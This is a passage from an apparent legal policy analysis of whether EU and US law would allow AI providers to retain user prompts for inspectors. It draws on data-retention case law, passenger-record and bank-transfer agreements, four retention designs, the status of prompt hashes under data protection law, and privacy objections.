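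The German law could help an inspector identify who sent the prompts, though it wouldn't preserve the prompts themselves. If an AI provider's log contained the IP addresses used in a 60-day campaign that ended 20 days ago, the oldest entries would be 80 days old. Internet access companies would still have the records that connect those addresses to subscribers.

### Do prompts need a stricter test than metadata?

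Prompts are content, and the Court has treated content as especially sensitive. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, it found that the directive left the essence of the right to private life intact because the directive didn't let authorities learn what people had said. In 2015, in a case brought by the privacy campaigner Max Schrems, the Court held that a law giving authorities general access to the content of communications violates that essence. No public benefit can justify such a law, because courts don't balance the essence of a right against other interests.

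In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights considered a Russian law that required messaging services to store the content of all messages for six months and give the security services access. The court held that general access to content without sufficient safeguards damaged the very essence of the right to private life.

Content is also harder to make safe. The Court could accept general retention of IP addresses because a company can store them separately from names and browsing records. Separate storage protects much less when someone describes their illness, job and marriage in a prompt, because all the revealing details are in the same text.

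However, the rulings on essence concerned laws that gave authorities general access to content. If a provider kept prompts sealed and a judge had to approve every opening, the authorities wouldn't have general access. The Strasbourg court also accepted in *Big Brother Watch* (2021) that states may intercept messages in bulk if they have strong safeguards at every stage.

EU law already requires investment firms to record telephone calls about their clients' trades and keep the recordings for at least five years. Unlike most chatbot use, these calls concern a narrow, regulated activity, and the firms must warn their clients about the recording. EU lawmakers also agreed in July to let online services resume voluntary scanning for child sexual abuse material, according to EUbusiness' *EU Council renews interim measure to detect child sexual abuse online* (2026). That scanning is limited to one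 kind of crime and doesn't require anyone to archive every message.

One can also question whether content deserves a stricter test than metadata. In *Tele2 Sverige*, the Court said that traffic and location data can be as sensitive as content, because together they reveal people's habits, movements and relationships. On this view, the Court already applies its strict test to metadata, and prompts should face the same test.

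A law that requires providers to keep everyone's readable prompts for crime investigations would probably fail even the test for metadata, so the choice between these views makes little difference to it. The choice matters more for short, sealed storage, which the Court hasn't considered. For such storage, the ban on general access to content gives lawmakers a strong reason to put a judge or an attested program between the inspector and the text.

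Retention of AI metadata may be easier to justify legally than retention of telecoms metadata, because an account code, a time and a token count show when someone used a chatbot, but not where they were or whom they know. A general duty to keep these fields might be lawful if providers stored names separately. Classifier results need more care, since a record that someone triggered a self-harm filter is itself sensitive.

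### Lessons from passenger records

An international inspector would need an agreement that lets a foreign or international body use the data. The EU can sign such an agreement, but the agreement must comply with the Charter. The Court said this in Opinion 1/15 (2017), on a draft agreement to give Canada the booking records of passengers flying there from the EU. These records include itineraries, contact details and payment information, and Canada planned to keep them for five years.

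The Court accepted that Canada could receive data about all passengers and check it automatically before they arrived. But the authorities would need new grounds, and normally approval from a court or an independent body, to use the records again during a passenger's stay. After passengers left, Canada could keep only the records of those whom objective evidence linked to a risk of terrorism or serious transnational crime. The Court also objected to transfers of sensitive data, such as details revealing a passenger's religion or health. The EU therefore couldn't conclude the agreement in that form.

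An AI law could follow the same pattern. Providers would seal all requests briefly, run an agreed check and delete everything except the records that gave a concrete reason for suspicion. The comparison is imperfect because states have always checked people at their borders, and someone who asks a chatbot a medical question hasn't crossed one. Booking records also have fixed fields, so a company can remove the sensitive ones, but it can't reliably remove sensitive details from free text.

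When the Court reviewed the EU's own passenger records law in 2022, it noted that human reviewers had rejected at least five out of six matches from automated passenger checks in 2018 and 2019. If an AI inspection scheme did no better, 600 flagged accounts would include at most 100 that deserved further attention. The law would have to specify who reviews the other 500 and how soon their records must be deleted.

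Older agreements can also stay in force without meeting the Court's later standards. The EU's 2012 agreement with the United States allows American authorities to keep passenger records for up to 15 years. The Commission concluded in 2021 that parts of the agreement didn't fully meet the requirements of the Court's Opinion 1/15, but the agreement stayed in force. An AI treaty should therefore have an expiry date or require the parties to renegotiate after such a finding.

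### Lessons from bank transfers

The Terrorist Finance Tracking Programme deals with data that investigators can't select in advance. Under an EU–US agreement in force since August 2010, Swift, a Belgian company that carries messages between banks, sends the US Treasury large sets of transfer data. Europol, the EU's police agency, first checks that each request is as narrow as possible. The Treasury may search the data only for people it already has reason to connect with terrorism. It may not use data mining, and it must delete unextracted data within five years. Independent overseers, including people appointed by the EU, can question searches and block them.

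The first audit, which Europol's data protection supervisors reported in 2011, found that the Treasury's written requests were too general for Europol to judge whether they were necessary. American officials had given Europol's staff further reasons orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the auditors couldn't check those reasons. Later joint reviews by the EU and the United States were more favourable and found that the overseers had blocked some searches.

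An AI inspector might also want to keep its reasons for an inspection secret, especially if they came from an intelligence agency. A treaty could let a small group of cleared auditors read those reasons, but it should require a written record of every request and search. Without that record, nobody could later tell whether a search was targeted or was a broad hunt for anything incriminating.

These safeguards can't stop a government from getting the same data in another way. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that an American intelligence agency had access to Swift's network outside the agreement. The European Parliament called for the agreement to be suspended, but the Commission said it had found no breach and kept the agreement in place.

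Rival states would probably find it easier to keep the text in the provider's country. If a trusted computer there tests 299 prompts and sends out only "pass", no user's data crosses the border. The parties wouldn't have to agree that a foreign inspector protects personal data as well as the EU does, which would be hard to establish for a rival power.

A treaty that included the United States would also have to satisfy American constitutional law, which puts more emphasis on access to records. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that made hotels show their guest registers to the police on demand. The hotels hadn't challenged the duty to keep the registers. The Court objected that they had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they could be punished for refusing it. US courts might therefore uphold a duty to keep AI logs even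 if they struck down an inspector's right to open them at will.

### Four designs and the 60-day campaign

Suppose a fraud campaign lasted 60 days and ended 20 days before anyone tried to save the records. With the ordinary 30-day retention period, only records from the last 10 days of the campaign, one sixth of its length, would survive. If the provider answers a billion requests a day, it normally has records of 30 billion requests in storage.

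Under the broadest design, providers keep everyone's requests for 180 days. Records of the whole campaign would survive even if the investigation began 120 days after the campaign ended. Old telecoms figures cited by Mildebrath and González Vidal suggest that 180 days would be long enough for most investigations. About 90 per cent of the data was no more than six months old when police first asked for it, though police may not request data they expect to be gone. But the provider would hold 180 billion requests, nearly all from innocent people, and the design closely resembles the directive that the Court annulled.

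A second design applies the 180-day period only to the most capable models. If these models receive a fifth of the traffic, the provider stores 36 billion requests to them and 24 billion to other models. If the culprits used the most capable models for half of the campaign, 58 per cent of the records survive. The share falls to 17 per cent if the culprits used only cheaper models, which are good enough for most fraudulent emails. This design suits an agreement about dangerous abilities that only the best models have.

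The legal status of a retention rule that covers users of popular models is less clear. Lawmakers could argue that the rule targets the risk, but the Court requires objective criteria that connect the stored data with serious crime, and using a popular model is hardly grounds for suspicion. A narrower rule, such as one covering only agent sessions that the provider's classifiers have flagged for cyberattacks, would have a better chance of being upheld.

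The third design leaves retention periods alone and lets an authority freeze a suspect's records. It adds almost nothing to the provider's storage, and the Court has expressly allowed freezing for serious crime. But a freeze 20 days after the campaign ends saves only one sixth of the records, and none from a customer with zero data retention. If the authority acted on day 40 of the campaign, it would save the previous 30 days of records, or half of the total. If the order also covered new records from the suspect's account, it would save 83 per cent.

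Since 18 August 2026, the e-Evidence Regulation has let authorities in one EU member state order a service provider in another to preserve or produce data, which should make it faster to freeze data across borders. A preservation order lasts 60 days and can be extended by 30. The regulation probably covers chatbots that store conversations for their users.

In the fourth design, customers hold the logs for 30 days and an inspector needs a warrant to open them. An honest customer that acts 20 days after the campaign can also supply one sixth of the records. If its log contains only 11 per cent of the requests, as it might under OpenAI's selective system, records of about 2 per cent of the requests survive. An early alert could save all the records if the customer copied its existing ones on day 20 of the campaign and kept the later ones, but a customer that ran the fraud might delete them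 all.

| Design | Share that survives | Requests in storage | Legal prospects in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, 180 days | 100% | 180 billion | Very poor |
| Most capable models only, 180 days | 17% to 100%, depending on the models used | 60 billion | Uncertain |
| Freeze on request | 17% | 30 billion, plus frozen records | Good |
| Customer-held logs, 30 days | Up to 17%, or nothing from a dishonest customer | Up to 30 billion, in customers' accounts | Fairly good while storage is a contractual choice |

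Customer-held logs would lose much of their legal advantage if the law required every customer to keep them. The Court treats compulsory storage itself as an interference with privacy, whoever reads the data later, so moving a general archive from the provider to its customers wouldn't make it targeted. Consumers also have no business cloud account to keep such a log in.

A fast procedure for freezing logs is therefore the safest starting point. Legislators could also require longer storage for flagged sessions on the most capable models, which would preserve more evidence without archiving everyone's conversations. This combination would still miss a fraudster whose requests looked innocent until a victim complained two months later.

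### Whether hashes of prompts are personal data

A provider that publishes a hash of its log wants to keep that hash after deleting the text. Whether it may do so indefinitely depends on what other data exists. While the provider has the prompt, the account details and the salt, it can link a record's hash to a person, so the hash is personal data for that provider.

Under the relative approach in *EDPS v SRB*, salted hashes are probably anonymous to an inspector who has only the hashes, with no text, salts or account codes to match them with. A Merkle root for a whole day's records is safer still.

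Unsalted hashes are riskier, because an inspector can guess a short prompt such as "am I pregnant" and check whether its hash matches. If such a hash came with an account code that the inspector could trace, it would be personal data even though the prompt never left the provider.

Once the provider has deleted the text, the salt and any link to the account, the remaining hash should normally be anonymous. France's privacy regulator took a similar view of cryptographic commitments in its 2018 guidance on blockchains, reasoning that nobody can establish what a commitment referred to once the information needed to check it is gone. A provider could therefore honour a user's erasure request without breaking the chain of published hashes. But if it kept the salt in a forgotten backup, the hash could still be personal data.

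### Privacy objections and replies

Any archive built for inspectors would also attract thieves. In 2024, intruders stole the call and text records of nearly all AT&T's mobile customers from a cloud account, and most of those records were from 2022. Keeping prompts for 180 days instead of 30 would expose six times as many requests in a single theft. Supporters can reply that ChatGPT and Claude already keep consumer chats until users delete them, but that doesn't help a bank that chose zero data retention because it didn't want a second copy. They can also reply that sealed storage with split keys would leave a thief with unreadable files, though this works only if the people who hold the keys protect them well.

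A government may also find new uses for an existing archive. Singapore promised in 2020 that data from its coronavirus app would be used only for contact tracing, but disclosed in January 2021 that the police could use it in criminal investigations. According to Mildebrath and González Vidal, French authorities appear able to freeze data that companies kept for national security and then use it to investigate crime, although the Court forbids this change of purpose. Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026) reports a plan to give Europol much wider access to personal data.

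A law can forbid other uses of the logs, including in civil lawsuits like the one in which newspapers obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations. But a later parliament can repeal that ban, and a foreign court might ignore it. Technical limits are somewhat stronger. If only a program that tests for biological weapons can open the logs, the police can't search them for tax fraud until somebody approves a new program. Quick deletion is stronger still, because no future government can reuse deleted records.

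People may also stop asking lawful questions if they think somebody is watching. In *Digital Rights Ireland*, the Court worried that general retention would make people feel they were under constant surveillance. The legal scholar Jon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism fell by around 20 per cent after the Snowden leaks in June 2013. The effect could be greater for chatbots, because people use their own words to ask them about affairs, illnesses and abuse.

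Supporters of inspection can answer that Wikipedia readers were reacting to secret mass surveillance, and that a public law with a narrow purpose and regular figures on how many records inspectors opened might frighten fewer people. This is plausible but untested on chatbot users. The study of crime in 11 countries suggests otherwise, because the fall in crime seemed to come more from people feeling watched than from arrests. If feeling watched deters criminals, even a public, narrow law may deter people from asking a chatbot embarrassing medical questions.

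The CCBE (2025), which represents Europe's bar associations, raises the more specific objection that retention could harm professional secrecy and the right to a fair trial. A lawyer's prompts may contain the whole defence, whereas telephone metadata shows only that a suspect called a defence lawyer. Exempting law firms would protect their clients, but it would also give a dishonest firm an obvious way to hide its AI use. A better rule might let firms keep their own logs and require a judge to appoint an independent lawyer to separate privileged material before an inspector reads the rest. Courts in several countries already use similar procedures when the police search a law office.
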